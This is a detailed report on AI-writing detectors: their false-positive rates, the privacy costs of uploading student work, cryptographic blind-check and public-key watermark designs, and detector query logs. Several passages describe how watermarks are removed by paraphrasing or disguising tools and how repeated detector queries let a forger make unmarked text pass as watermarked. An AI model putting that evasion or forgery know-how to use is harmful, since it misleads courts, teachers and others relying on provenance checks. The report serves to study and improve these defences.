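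Washington State and Minnesota give privacy as a separate reason. Davis warns that sending student work to an outside detector could violate students' intellectual property rights, the student-records law FERPA and perhaps the health-privacy law HIPAA. Minnesota considers such uploads a FERPA violation and adds that many tools don't disclose how they store student work or whether they train on it. It also objects that it has no licensed detector, so instructors would be using services nobody at the university had vetted, though a contract with one company could address that last concern.

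A university that turns off an AI detector may still send essays to the company that made it. Washington State and Boise State still use Turnitin to check for plagiarism, so Turnitin receives their students' essays under the licence in its user terms. Those students are safer from false accusations but gain little privacy.

### What recent tests found

The best-known evidence of unfair detectors comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. One flagged nearly 98%, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Do, who founded an education-technology company, still relies on the 61% figure, but it comes from a small sample and detectors from 2023. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing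 Assessment* (2026) cites later evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

Recent tests of the best commercial classifiers found far fewer errors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used passages ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of published research. The research organisation Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of detectors on work by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used real applications to a master's programme in public policy. All the samples in the table predate widespread use of ChatGPT, so an "AI" verdict on any of them is almost certainly wrong.

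| Test | Human-written sample | Pangram false positives | GPTZero false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0–0.75%, depending on genre | 0–2.4%, depending on genre |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | Application essays from 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% of essays | 0.1–0.3% of essays |

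A detector that made no errors on Epoch AI's 495 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, and the uncertainty is somewhat greater because the passages include five from each author. Jabarian and Imas also measured each detector's errors on the same passages they had used to choose its cut-off, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they are.

The admissions essays are the closest to ordinary student work. Isley and colleagues found that errors were no more common for international applicants or people who had taken English proficiency tests. If Washington State had used a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate, and 3% of the assessments had been AI-written, it would have wrongly flagged about 144 human-written assessments. Only 3.5% of its flags would have been wrong, compared with 26% at a 1% false positive rate.

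None of these tests covered Turnitin's detector, and free tools can be much worse. Jabarian and Imas found that RoBERTa, an open-source classifier, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Jeong works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

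Evidence on autistic writers is more limited. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a 2019 OpenAI detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap remained when they cut the posts to equal length. They didn't test any current commercial product.

Even a good detector's error rate depends on how people use it. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use, Pangram's false positives rose from at most 0.5% of applicants to between 6.3% and 11.9%, depending on the year. In the same study, removing essay prompts and student details before the check changed the verdict on 865 essays from AI to non-AI across all six years of applications. A teacher who deletes the heading and the question before pasting in an essay may therefore get a better result and protect the student's name.

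Whether a student's work is flagged as AI-written can also depend on which company's detector the school uses. In a sample of 1,000 newspaper articles, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

Detectors are less reliable on human work that an AI has polished. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the 2013–2015 abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. The instructions let the model do more than fix grammar, so some universities would forbid this kind of help. But a student who wrote the argument and had an AI smooth the prose could get the same label as one who wrote nothing.

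People who try to hide AI use may be caught less often. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written versions through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises machine text, and Pangram and GPTZero then caught fewer than 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different disguising program, so the result may depend on the program and the date. If students who disguise AI text escape detection, the school exposes everyone's work to catch only those who don't disguise it.

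Turning the detector off does not end suspicion, however. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. GPTZero had classed as human about a third of the essays the officers suspected. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. A teacher who guesses sends nothing to an outside company, but the guess may be less accurate than a good classifier, and the student has no way to test it.

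### If the detector were perfect

A detector that never made mistakes would remove the strongest reason universities give for rejecting these tools. It would end false accusations and any bias against non-native or autistic writers. Honest students would not need to hand over drafts to clear their names or worry that a plain sentence looked machine-made.

Even a perfect detector would not settle which uses of AI are wrong. In August 2026 the student newspaper at UC Berkeley checked an opinion piece by Zvezdelina Stankova, a mathematics professor, with Pangram, which rated it 33% AI-generated. Stankova said she had used AI only for editing. Palmer (2026) reports in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* that academics have no consensus on where acceptable help ends, and that fear of anti-AI bias discourages many from disclosing their use.

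A correct verdict can still harm the person checked. Santiago Schnell resigned as provost of Dartmouth College in October 2026 after journalists reported that a detector had flagged some of his published writing. He admitted using an AI model to help him write but said it hadn't replaced his research or judgement. Reed Albergotti, the *Semafor* editor who broke the story, later regretted that it had led to a "shame-and-blame witch hunt". Supporters of checking can fairly reply that readers deserved to know, but anyone can now run years of a person's published work through a detector without the author's consent.

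Even a perfect detector would still create distrust, because it would scan students whom nobody had reason to suspect. The concerns about consent, student records and intellectual property would also remain. At Washington State, with 3% of assessments AI-written, a perfect detector would examine about 144,000 human-written assessments to find fewer than 4,500 AI-written ones. That is 32 human-written assessments for every AI-written one it found, compared with 36 for the imperfect detector in the worked example. To reduce that exposure substantially, the university would have to check fewer assessments or find a way to check them without letting the company read them.

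## Detection services that cannot read what they check

Part of the conflict between checking and privacy comes from the way companies build their detectors. A company that holds a secret detection key has to take part in the check, but it doesn't have to receive the text. Cryptographic methods let one party apply a secret key to another party's data without seeing the data, and several research groups have used these or related methods for AI detection.

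Luan and colleagues built VOW, a blind check for watermarked text, for organisations that want to know whether their own reports or code came from a particular AI system. VOW is meant to keep those files private and let the organisations verify the answer themselves.

### How the blind check works

VOW changes the green-red test so that it can work without the service seeing the text. The original scheme splits the whole vocabulary at each position, so to check a token without revealing it, the user would have to compare it with a hidden list of thousands of tokens. VOW instead computes a colour for each combination of three tokens. It feeds a token, the two tokens before it and the key into a function that returns a random-looking number, and the token is green if that number falls in the lower half of the range.

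Luan and colleagues call each combination a context-token pair, where the context is the two earlier tokens. A check then consists of a few hundred small, separate questions, each of which the user can disguise.

Before anyone uses the system, the AI company publishes a signed setup record. The record contains a public key that matches the secret detection key. It also fixes how to split text into tokens, what share of pairs should be green by chance, and what score counts as a positive result, so the company can't change the rules once it knows who is asking. A check has five steps:

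1. The user's software splits the text into pairs and drops any repeats.
2. It turns each pair into a number, disguises that with a fresh random number, and sends the disguised numbers to the service.
3. The service applies its secret key to each one and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key matching the public one.
4. The user's software checks the proof and stops if it fails.
5. It removes the disguise, works out the colour of each pair, counts the green ones and runs the statistical test.

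### One pair through the exchange

Suppose the text contains the words "the committee rejected", and each word is one token. The context is "the committee" and the token is "rejected". Real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long, but the arithmetic also works with small ones. In this example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The service's secret key is 7, and its public key is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

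| Who | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User | Turn the pair into a number with a public function | 3 |
| User | Disguise it with the random number 4: 3⁴ = 81 | 12 (sent to the service) |
| Service | Apply the secret key: 12⁷ | 16 (sent to the user) |
| User | Remove the disguise: 16³ = 4,096 | 2 |

The last step works because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps. Raising a number to the fourth power and then to the third is the same as raising it to the twelfth, which returns the original number. The final 2 is what the service would have got by applying its key to the undisguised number, since 3⁷ = 2,187 also leaves a remainder of 2. The user's software then feeds the 2 and the original pair into another public function, which gives a result between 0 and 1. A result of 0.31 would make the pair green because it is below 0.5.

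The service has seen only the number 12. If the pair had produced 8 instead of 3, a random number of 7 would also have given 12. For every possible starting number, exactly one random number gives 12, so the service cannot learn anything about the pair from the 12.

Someone who recorded the exchange and later bought a far more powerful computer still couldn't work out the pair, because this protection doesn't depend on a calculation being difficult. The company's key is less well protected. In the example, anyone could find it from the public key by trying ten values, and real systems prevent this only by using much larger numbers.

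The proof in step 3 shows that the same power turned 12 into 16 and 2 into 13, without revealing that power. One 64-byte proof covers all the pairs in a text. If the service gets a single pair wrong, the user's software rejects the whole batch and can't identify the wrong answer.

A bank that asks an AI company whether its model wrote a fraudulent letter would no longer have to trust the answer. The company could refuse to respond, but it couldn't turn a positive result into a negative one without the proof failing. The bank could also keep a record of the exchange, including its random numbers, and give it to a court with the letter. The court could then repeat the calculation without the company's help. The court would have to see the letter, but the bank would decide whether to show it.

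The proof covers only how the service applied the key. It doesn't show that the company marks everything it promised to mark, or that it has kept the key away from other software. The user could also mislead a reviewer by submitting a short excerpt, which makes a negative result more likely.

### What the service still learns

The service learns how many pairs the user sent, so it can roughly estimate the text's length. A 200-token text, for example, contains at most 198 pairs. This usually matters little, but a company that knew a leaked memo contained exactly 1,212 different pairs could search its records for a request of that size. Users could hide the number by adding dummy pairs, but VOW's procedure for later review requires the recorded pairs to match the text one for one, so the designers would have to change that procedure first.

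According to Luan and colleagues, the protection also doesn't cover the user's account, the time of the request, or how the user divides the work into requests. The service also sees the user's IP address, unless the user hides it some other way. A check can leave four kinds of record. A blind check keeps the content and the result from the service, but it doesn't remove the query log or any link between the account and a named person.

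A teacher who has to ask several companies about one essay could disguise it so that none of them can read it. But the disguise also prevents the companies from telling when somebody is using the detector's answers to build a fake watermarked text.

### Accuracy and running costs

Luan and colleagues tested VOW on text from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. They set the threshold so that about one unmarked text in 100,000 should be flagged as AI-made by chance. At that threshold, VOW detected 99.4% of marked texts with 200 tokens and 93.6% of those with 100.

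They then ran the check on a million unmarked web texts, and it wrongly flagged six. With so few errors, the true figure could be anywhere from two to 14 per million. The result supports the intended rate of ten per million but doesn't show that VOW does better. At that rate, Washington State University would have had one or two false flags in autumn 2024, compared with the roughly 1,485 it estimated for Turnitin. But VOW would only catch students who used a watermarked AI system and left most of its wording unchanged.

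Checking a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds of computing, excluding network time, compared with 118 milliseconds for the ordinary green-red test. The exchange uses about 13.5 times as much data as the text, so a 3,000-character essay would need about 40 kilobytes, less than a typical photo.

The AI company does most of the extra computing, because giving every pair its own colour slows down text generation. The Qwen model chooses each token from about 152,000 possibilities, and colouring them all raised the time per token from 25 milliseconds to 429. VOW avoids this by drawing a token first and checking its colour afterwards. It always keeps a green token. It keeps a red one about 5% of the time and otherwise draws again. This gives each token exactly the same odds as colouring the whole vocabulary would, and takes only about 1.9 draws per token.

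With this shortcut, the time per token rose from 25 to 31 milliseconds when the model wrote one text at a time, and from 33 to 80 milliseconds when it wrote 32 at once. The 32-text figures are closer to what a large company would face, because commercial chatbots serve many users at once.

The watermark also makes the model slightly worse at precise tasks. Its score fell from 81.1% to 78.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 54.9% to 50.0% on the HumanEval programming test. The standard green-red watermark lowered both scores further, to 75.6% and 45.7%, so the blind check doesn't seem to be the cause.

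Luan and colleagues had two AI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, paraphrase marked passages. VOW then found fewer than 10% of them, even with a much looser threshold that allows one false alarm in 100. Each colour depends on three consecutive tokens, so changing one word can give three pairs new, random colours. Replacing 30% of the nouns, verbs and similar words with synonyms did less damage, and VOW still found more than 85% of the longer passages.

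None of the other watermarks in the comparison reliably survived paraphrasing either. If a student has put an essay through a rewriting tool, a negative result from any of them is therefore weak evidence that AI did not write it.

### Proofs that hide the key but not the text

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) is designed to protect a different secret, the key used to detect a watermark. An AI company that goes to court over misuse of its model would normally have to reveal this key to prove that a text carries its watermark. Revealing it would make the watermark easier to remove from other texts.

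PVMark uses a zero-knowledge proof. The company publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the key without revealing it. It then runs the green-red test and produces a proof that it counted the green tokens correctly with that key. The court can check the proof and calculate the score itself without learning the key.

The text, however, is a public input to the proof. The company has to read it to run the test, and so does anyone who checks the proof. This suits a text that is already public, such as a fake news article whose origin is in dispute, but not a document that a teacher or a law firm wants to keep private.

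PVMark also takes far more computing than VOW. Its fastest version merges the work on many batches of tokens before proving it. For a text of 2,000 tokens, this version took about 30 seconds to prepare and produce the proof for the green-red watermark, and about 175 seconds for an adapted version of Google's SynthID text watermark. Checking the proof took less than two seconds. The time needed to produce a proof is reasonable for a court case but too long for checking every essay in a large course.

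The AI company would also have to change how it marks text. Duan and colleagues replaced some of the watermark's functions with ones that take less computation to prove. Widely used functions such as SHA-256 were unsuitable, partly because their outputs don't spread evenly over the range of numbers that the proof system uses.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

A company could avoid handling private texts by publishing everything people need to check its watermark. The difficulty is doing this without helping forgers. *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark with a secret key for adding it and a public key for checking it. Users would run the check offline, so the company would receive neither the text nor a record of the check.

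When the AI writes a text, the company chooses a 32-bit code, signs it, and publishes the signed record in a registry. The software expands the code into 96 yes-or-no equations, and every token the AI might write counts as a vote on one of them. The AI favours tokens that count towards the correct answers. To check a text, the user's software collects the votes, takes the majority answer for each equation, and looks in the registry for a signed code that matches.

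Spreading the code over many votes helps the watermark survive editing. In tests with 30 prompts and texts of 2,000 tokens, the check accepted all 30 unaltered texts and at least 29 of 30 after each of eight kinds of editing, such as deleting a tenth of the tokens at random. For 500-token texts, the lowest acceptance rate after editing was 80%.

These tests leave out the most important part of the system, the step that lets the public read the votes without the secret key. Fu and colleagues used a placeholder for that step and haven't yet built the real one. Their results show that the voting can survive editing, but not that a public version would resist forgers.

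The error results are also hard to interpret. An unmarked text should agree with about half of the equations by chance, and the check accepts texts that agree with at least half, so many unmarked texts should have passed. None of the 90 negative tests did, even when Fu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 30%. Because the published rule doesn't predict this, the lack of false positives is weak evidence of how a finished system would behave.

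DHMark would also create a privacy problem for the person who used the AI. The checker needs the "public context" of the text, which includes the prompt, the model and its settings. A teacher usually has none of these. If the company published them, it would reveal what its users asked. The registry contains only a hash of the context, but somebody who guessed the whole context correctly could compute the same hash and confirm that the company's AI had answered that prompt.

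Luan and colleagues tested two other text watermarks that users can check on their own. PDW hides a digital signature in the text. It needs about 1,000 tokens, and it damaged the writing so badly that the model solved only 1.4% of the school mathematics problems. UPV trains one neural network to mark text and another to detect the mark, and makes the detector public. It kept most of the model's quality and checked a text in only 8 milliseconds, but it wrongly flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts. That rate is far lower than many classifiers' rates, but roughly 290 times VOW's. Users also can't confirm that UPV's public detector matches the marking software, because no proof links the two.

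### Public checks for images

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) applies a similar idea to images. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and turn it into a picture in steps. PP-Mark hides a pattern in the starting noise. The pattern depends on the prompt, the model, the image size, a random seed and the producer's secret key. To check an image, the user's software runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then measures how well it matches the expected pattern. This takes 0.72 seconds and doesn't require sending the image to the producer.

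On its own, this quick check is vulnerable to forgery. Ko and Kim simulated an attacker who had full access to the detector and made tiny changes to unmarked images to get them to pass. The attack succeeded on 76% of images against PP-Mark's quick check and on all of them against six rival watermarks. With a public detector, forgers can see whether each change brings them closer to a pass.

A fuller check adds a receipt containing a zero-knowledge proof that the pattern came from someone with the secret key. None of the forged images passed it. Ko and Kim estimate that issuing a receipt would take 17 seconds, and the file is 2.81 megabytes. The receipt is valid only for the exact pixels of one image, so cropping or compressing the image makes it useless. The quick check can still recognise many altered copies.

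Both checks need metadata specific to the image, so someone who receives only a screenshot has nothing to compare it with. Content Credentials have the same weakness. Ko and Kim acknowledge that if users trust the signer and only want to know whether an image has changed, a signed hash would be simpler and sufficient. Unlike a signed hash, PP-Mark proves how the producer created the watermark and can recognise some edited images.

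The user's software also needs a way to run the image backwards through the image generator. That is straightforward with an open model like Stable Diffusion, but the owner of a closed generator would probably have to release part of its system.

### Running the detector on the user's own device

The simplest way to keep a document private is to check it without sending it to an outside service. Classifiers allow this because they need no secret key. If the classifier runs on a laptop, no outside service receives the document or the result, or can detect that a check took place. If it runs on a school server, the essays stay within the school, but the school could still keep a log.

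The main drawback is lower accuracy. The classifiers that did best in recent tests, Pangram's and GPTZero's, run on the companies' own servers. A teacher who chose a downloadable classifier such as RoBERTa to protect students' privacy would expose far more of them to false accusations.

Even if detector companies released their better models despite the risk from cheats, a downloaded copy would become outdated unless the company kept updating it for new AI models. A company might prefer to license its model to universities to limit who had copies, but a single leaked copy would be enough to help cheats.

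VOW's method can't easily solve this problem for classifiers. The green-red test checks each small group of words separately and then counts the results. A neural-network classifier uses the whole passage at once, so disguising each group of words with its own random number would destroy the information it depends on.

### Disguising names before classification

Users could instead hide the most sensitive details and let the service read the rest. *DP-MGTD* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that finds names, places, organisations, dates and amounts of money, then changes them before a classifier processes the text. This protects users only if the changes happen on their device.

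The method uses differential privacy. The basic promise is that changing one private detail in the original can't make any particular output much more or less likely:

Pr[output from text A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from text B]

Here texts A and B differ in one detail, such as a name. A smaller value of ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, means stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.1 times as likely for one text as for the other, while with ε at 2 the limit is about 7.4 times.

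The software usually replaces a name with a random one from a list. With a list of 1,000 names and a privacy budget of 2, it would keep the real name less than 0.3% of the time. It adds random noise to numbers. If the whole budget of 2 went to one amount of money, the altered figure would be off by about $5,000 on average. With a budget of 0.1, it would be off by about $100,000.

If software replaces names and amounts before the text is sent, "Maria owes the clinic $85,000 for her treatment" might become "Peter owes the clinic $91,300 for her treatment". The service no longer receives Maria's name or the exact debt, but the text still shows that somebody owes a clinic a large sum. A personal essay about an illness or a draft business plan could still be revealing even if every name were replaced. The software will also fail to recognise some names and leave them unchanged.

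The system makes 30 altered copies of each text, with privacy budgets that rise in equal steps from 0.1 to 2. Wang and colleagues state their privacy guarantee for each copy separately, and they also give the standard rule that budgets add up when someone sees several outputs. If the service received all 30 copies, the total would be 31.5. The formula would then allow the same output to be about 48 trillion times as likely for one text as for another, which is no meaningful limit.

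The practical risk is smaller for names than for numbers. Even with 30 copies, the chance that Maria's real name appears in any of them is about 5% with a list of 1,000 names. But someone could combine the 30 altered versions of her debt to cancel out much of the noise. If the debt received the whole budget each time, this would narrow the figure to within roughly $2,000. In a text with more private details, each detail would get a smaller share of the budget, and so more noise.

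### Did the noise make detection more accurate?

Wang and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy as well as privacy. They say the noise makes human and AI text easier to tell apart because altering the details affects the two differently. They used text from five AI models and three broad subject areas, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Two trained classifiers, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, scored between 0.973 and 0.998 with the method and no higher than 0.667 without it.

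That comparison is weaker than it looks, because RoBERTa and DistilBERT seem to have learned nothing useful, so almost any working method would have beaten them. RoBERTa scored exactly 0.667 in 13 of its 15 ordinary tests. If half the texts are AI-made, a detector that labels everything as AI gets the same score, because it catches every AI text but half of its flags are wrong. DistilBERT scored even lower in every ordinary test.

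The new method also has other advantages over the old ones, because it examines 30 versions of each text and passes its measurements to an additional classifier, which Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the data. They don't report running this classifier on 30 unaltered copies, so it is unclear whether the noise helped or the extra training produced all of the improvement.

Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on labelled examples, is a more useful comparison because the original version worked reasonably well. The new version's score was 0.015 to 0.123 higher, but even here it had the additional trained classifier, which the original lacked.

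The choice of texts could also explain some of the gain. Wang and colleagues kept only texts with at least one name, at least one number and more than three such details per 1,000 characters. The human texts came from Wikipedia, the research-paper site arXiv and Project Gutenberg. If these contained more names and dates than the AI texts, the software would have changed them more. The classifier could then have learned to recognise texts full of names and dates, which wouldn't help much in checking a student's essay.

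Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the cause of the improvement, but their results show that a trained classifier can still separate these two collections after software has scrambled the names and numbers.

### What exists and what adoption would take

The table compares the designs by who can read the content and what else the user needs.

| Design | Who can read the content | What stays hidden | What the user needs | Stage |
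|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOW (Luan and colleagues) | The user | Text and result from the AI company; key from the user | The company's help with every check | Tested prototype |
| PVMark (Duan and colleagues) | The key holder and anyone who checks the proof | Key from everyone else | A key holder willing to produce a proof | Tested prototype |
| DHMark (Fu and colleagues) | The user | Text from the AI company; writing key from the public | The prompt, settings and signed records | Prototype without its public-key step |
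| PP-Mark (Ko and Kim) | The user | Image from the producer; key from the public | The image's metadata, plus a receipt for the full check | Published code, tested on two image models |
| Classifier on a laptop | The user | Everything, including the fact of the check | Software and a fast enough computer | Available, but often inaccurate |
| DP-MGTD (Wang and colleagues) | The user; the service sees all but the disguised details | Most real names and numbers from the service | Software to change them first | Tested prototype |

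Google's SynthID portal still requires users to upload the content they want checked. The cryptography behind VOW is much more mature than VOW itself. It has a published internet standard and is also used in Privacy Pass, a system that lets people get past website security checks anonymously.

To offer VOW, an AI company would have to change how it watermarks text. The method works only when each small group of tokens has its own colour, so Google, for example, couldn't simply add it to the current SynthID. Text the company had already produced would keep its old watermark and still need an ordinary check.

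The company would also have to manage its keys carefully, because each new key needs its own setup record and a user with an undated text might have to test it against several keys. If the company changed its key every month and a user tested a text against two years' worth, the chance of a false positive would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 4,200. Users would need software from someone they trust, since a dishonest program could send the text elsewhere before disguising it. Ideally, the code would be public so that independent experts could inspect it.

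Companies have some reason to accept this work. A service that never receives confidential documents can't leak them and doesn't have to protect them or hand them over to a court. But writing would be slower and the service would lose the ability to inspect what people submit, while most of the privacy benefit would go to its users.

The law gives companies little incentive to use blind checks. The EU's duty to make AI content detectable doesn't require them. Under California's "strictly necessary" limit, a working blind check could strengthen the argument that a company doesn't need to receive the file, but that limit doesn't cover text, the only kind of content VOW works on.

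## Why operators want to log detector queries, and the alternatives

A blind check stops a detector's operator from reading what people submit, but operators have good reasons to want to read and record it. Each answer from a detector reveals a little about the mark it looks for. One answer is almost useless to a cheat, but thousands can help someone add the mark to text the AI never wrote or remove it from a fake. Operators usually rely on a query log to find and stop misuse.

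### How a detector's answers help forgers

Luan and colleagues tested the forgery risk on VOW, their own blind check. They generated 1,000 texts with a small language model that had no watermark and no access to the key, guided only by VOW's results. All 1,000 passed as watermarked at VOW's usual threshold. None passed in a control run where the software couldn't act on the results. The method also worked every time against one ordinary green-red detector and 90% of the time against another.

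The forged texts were almost as fluent as ordinary watermarked text, with a perplexity of 5.7 against 5.2 (lower is more fluent). VOW's cryptographic proof does not protect against forgery, because the service did apply its key correctly to every query. A forger could write a defamatory letter and obtain a valid proof that it carries an AI company's watermark.

Forging takes far more requests than honest checking. Each forged text of 300 pairs needed about 450 queries, sent one at a time, while an honest user sends all 300 pairs in one request.

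Repeated answers can also help someone remove a watermark, because they show when an altered file no longer triggers the detector. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, tells developers not to use repeated queries to "reverse-engineer, remove, or evade a watermark", and says strict rate limits help prevent misuse. This concern predates chatbots, and Luan and colleagues cite earlier research on media watermarks that analysed how much information repeated yes-or-no answers leak.

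Preventing the removal of marks, though, is a weaker reason for operators to monitor detector queries than preventing forgery. Paraphrasing hid most of VOW's marked texts without any queries to the detector. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) cites a July Reuters analysis in which Meta's public detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Someone removing a mark can use a detector to check when to stop, but fragile marks can be removed without one.

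Some uploads are illegal. Anyone, including a frightened teenager who wants to prove that a picture of them is fake, can send a detector sexual images of children. In the United States, online services that learn of such images generally have to report them to a national clearinghouse, and since 2024 they have had to preserve the reported material for a year. The law doesn't require them to search for it. A service that reads uploads may therefore have to keep some of the most sensitive ones. A service that can't read them has nothing to report, but operators can fairly object that it also gives them no chance to notice a serious crime.

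### Who can use the detectors now

Google used to control misuse of its SynthID Detector by vetting applicants. Google's *SynthID Detector* invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist when the portal launched in May 2025. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* still required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals. They had to give their outlet's name and web address and a work email linked to a Google Account, which the form said was "for security reasons".

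Google dropped the vetting in October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone site for checking media from Google and its partners. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists the partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

Users still have to identify themselves. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) reports asking Google whether people could check a file without logging in. A representative replied that they need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

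Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the portal has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after returning the result, but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. Such a signature is a short code computed from the file, and could let Google recognise the file if someone uploaded it again within that time.

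Deleting the file doesn't delete the record that a particular account used the portal. When someone signs in through Apple or OpenAI, that company normally also learns of the visit.

Other services limit access in different ways. The table draws on Google's Gemini app help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, OpenAI's help page about the marks in its output, and the press terms of Resemble AI (2026), which sells a detector.

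| Service | Who can use it | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Daily limits; no bulk checking by software |
| Check inside the Gemini app | Anyone signed in with a personal or qualifying work account | About 10 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files in any 24 hours |
| OpenAI's check for images, audio and PDFs | The public, through a web page; developers, through the API | Rate limits, which newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply to raise |
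| OpenAI's text detector | Research, academic and similar institutions that OpenAI approves | Case-by-case review |
| Resemble AI's free press tier | News organisations | Resemble AI can ask for press credentials at any time |

OpenAI restricts access to its text detector most tightly. Customers who turn on text watermarking for their own products don't get the detector, and a teacher who wants to check a suspicious essay can't apply for access as an individual. Its programme for higher limits on other media excludes commercial fraud prevention, so a bank checking recordings in bulk has to stay within the default limits.

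OpenAI's help page says it doesn't store content submitted for checking "unless legally required". Its developer guide says these checks aren't eligible for Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps approved customers' requests out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Both statements can be true if OpenAI discards the file but keeps a record of the request. Neither statement specifies how long OpenAI would keep such a record. According to InfoQ (2026), Google also says the detection API it offers to selected Google Cloud customers doesn't store the images it processes.

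### What happens to logs once they exist

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing it for copyright infringement, argued that those chats might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

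The order covered free and paid personal accounts, as well as API customers without a Zero Data Retention agreement. Hundreds of millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit could no longer permanently delete their chats. The requirement to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved under the order. In November, the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

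The order didn't affect customers with Zero Data Retention because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. Detection checks don't qualify for that arrangement, so a similar order could cover any record OpenAI keeps of them. A promise to store nothing "unless legally required" would also allow storage under such an order.

Police can use logs to trace a text back to a person. In October 2025, Forbes reported that investigators in a child-exploitation case had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify the user behind prompts they already had, the first known US warrant of its kind. An investigator, or an employer with a court order, could similarly use a detector's log to find which account had checked a leaked memo.

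Records that leave out the content of queries can still be stolen. In November 2025, OpenAI told API customers that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, a firm that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website. The stolen data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers. A similar theft from a detector would reveal who had used it to check documents.

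The operator may also find new uses for a log. An AI company that records detection queries can see which publishers are looking for its output, and a publisher preparing a lawsuit would not want the company to know it was looking.

No widely reported court order, warrant or breach has yet involved an AI detector's query log, but GPTZero's and Pangram's terms allow for legal demands, so one is possible. The ChatGPT cases involved a chatbot rather than a detector, but they show what courts and police will ask for once an AI company has the records.

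### Anonymous tokens with a daily limit

An operator that only wants to limit volume doesn't need to know who sent each query. An anonymous token is a single-use digital pass that proves permission to use a service without saying who holds it. Privacy Pass, which shares VOW's cryptography, works this way. With ten checks a day, a detector could use tokens as follows:

1. The user signs in. The user's software makes up ten random serial numbers, disguises them and sends the disguised versions.
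2. The service confirms that this account hasn't yet had its ten tokens today, applies a secret key to each disguised number and returns the results.
3. The software removes the disguise. Each serial number, together with its result, is now a token.
4. To check a file, the software sends the file and one token, without signing in.
5. The service applies its key to the serial number and confirms that it gets the same result. It then looks for the number on a list of spent tokens, adds it if it isn't there, and runs the check.

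The numbers from the VOW example work here too. Suppose a public function turns a serial number into 3. When the service issues the token, it sees only the disguised 12 and returns 16. The user removes the disguise from 16 to get 2. When the user spends the token, the service sees 3 and 2 and confirms that its key turns 3 into 2. Only a random number that never left the user's device connects 3 to 12.

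If the service changes its token key every day, nobody can hoard tokens, and the service can erase yesterday's list of used ones. The service must also use the same key for everyone, because a dishonest operator could give people different keys and use them to recognise each person. A proof like VOW's prevents this.

The operator still knows that an account collected tokens on a given day, though not whether the user spent them or on what. Timing and IP addresses can undo this protection, because someone who collects a token and spends it two seconds later from the same address is easy to match. Software could avoid the timing problem by collecting tokens every morning whether or not the user needs them, and a relay run by another organisation could hide the address. Tokens also protect users better when many people use the service. Google says people make a million verification requests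 a day across its tools, Rijo reports, so one visitor is hard to single out. A detector with 20 users a day would protect each of them much less.

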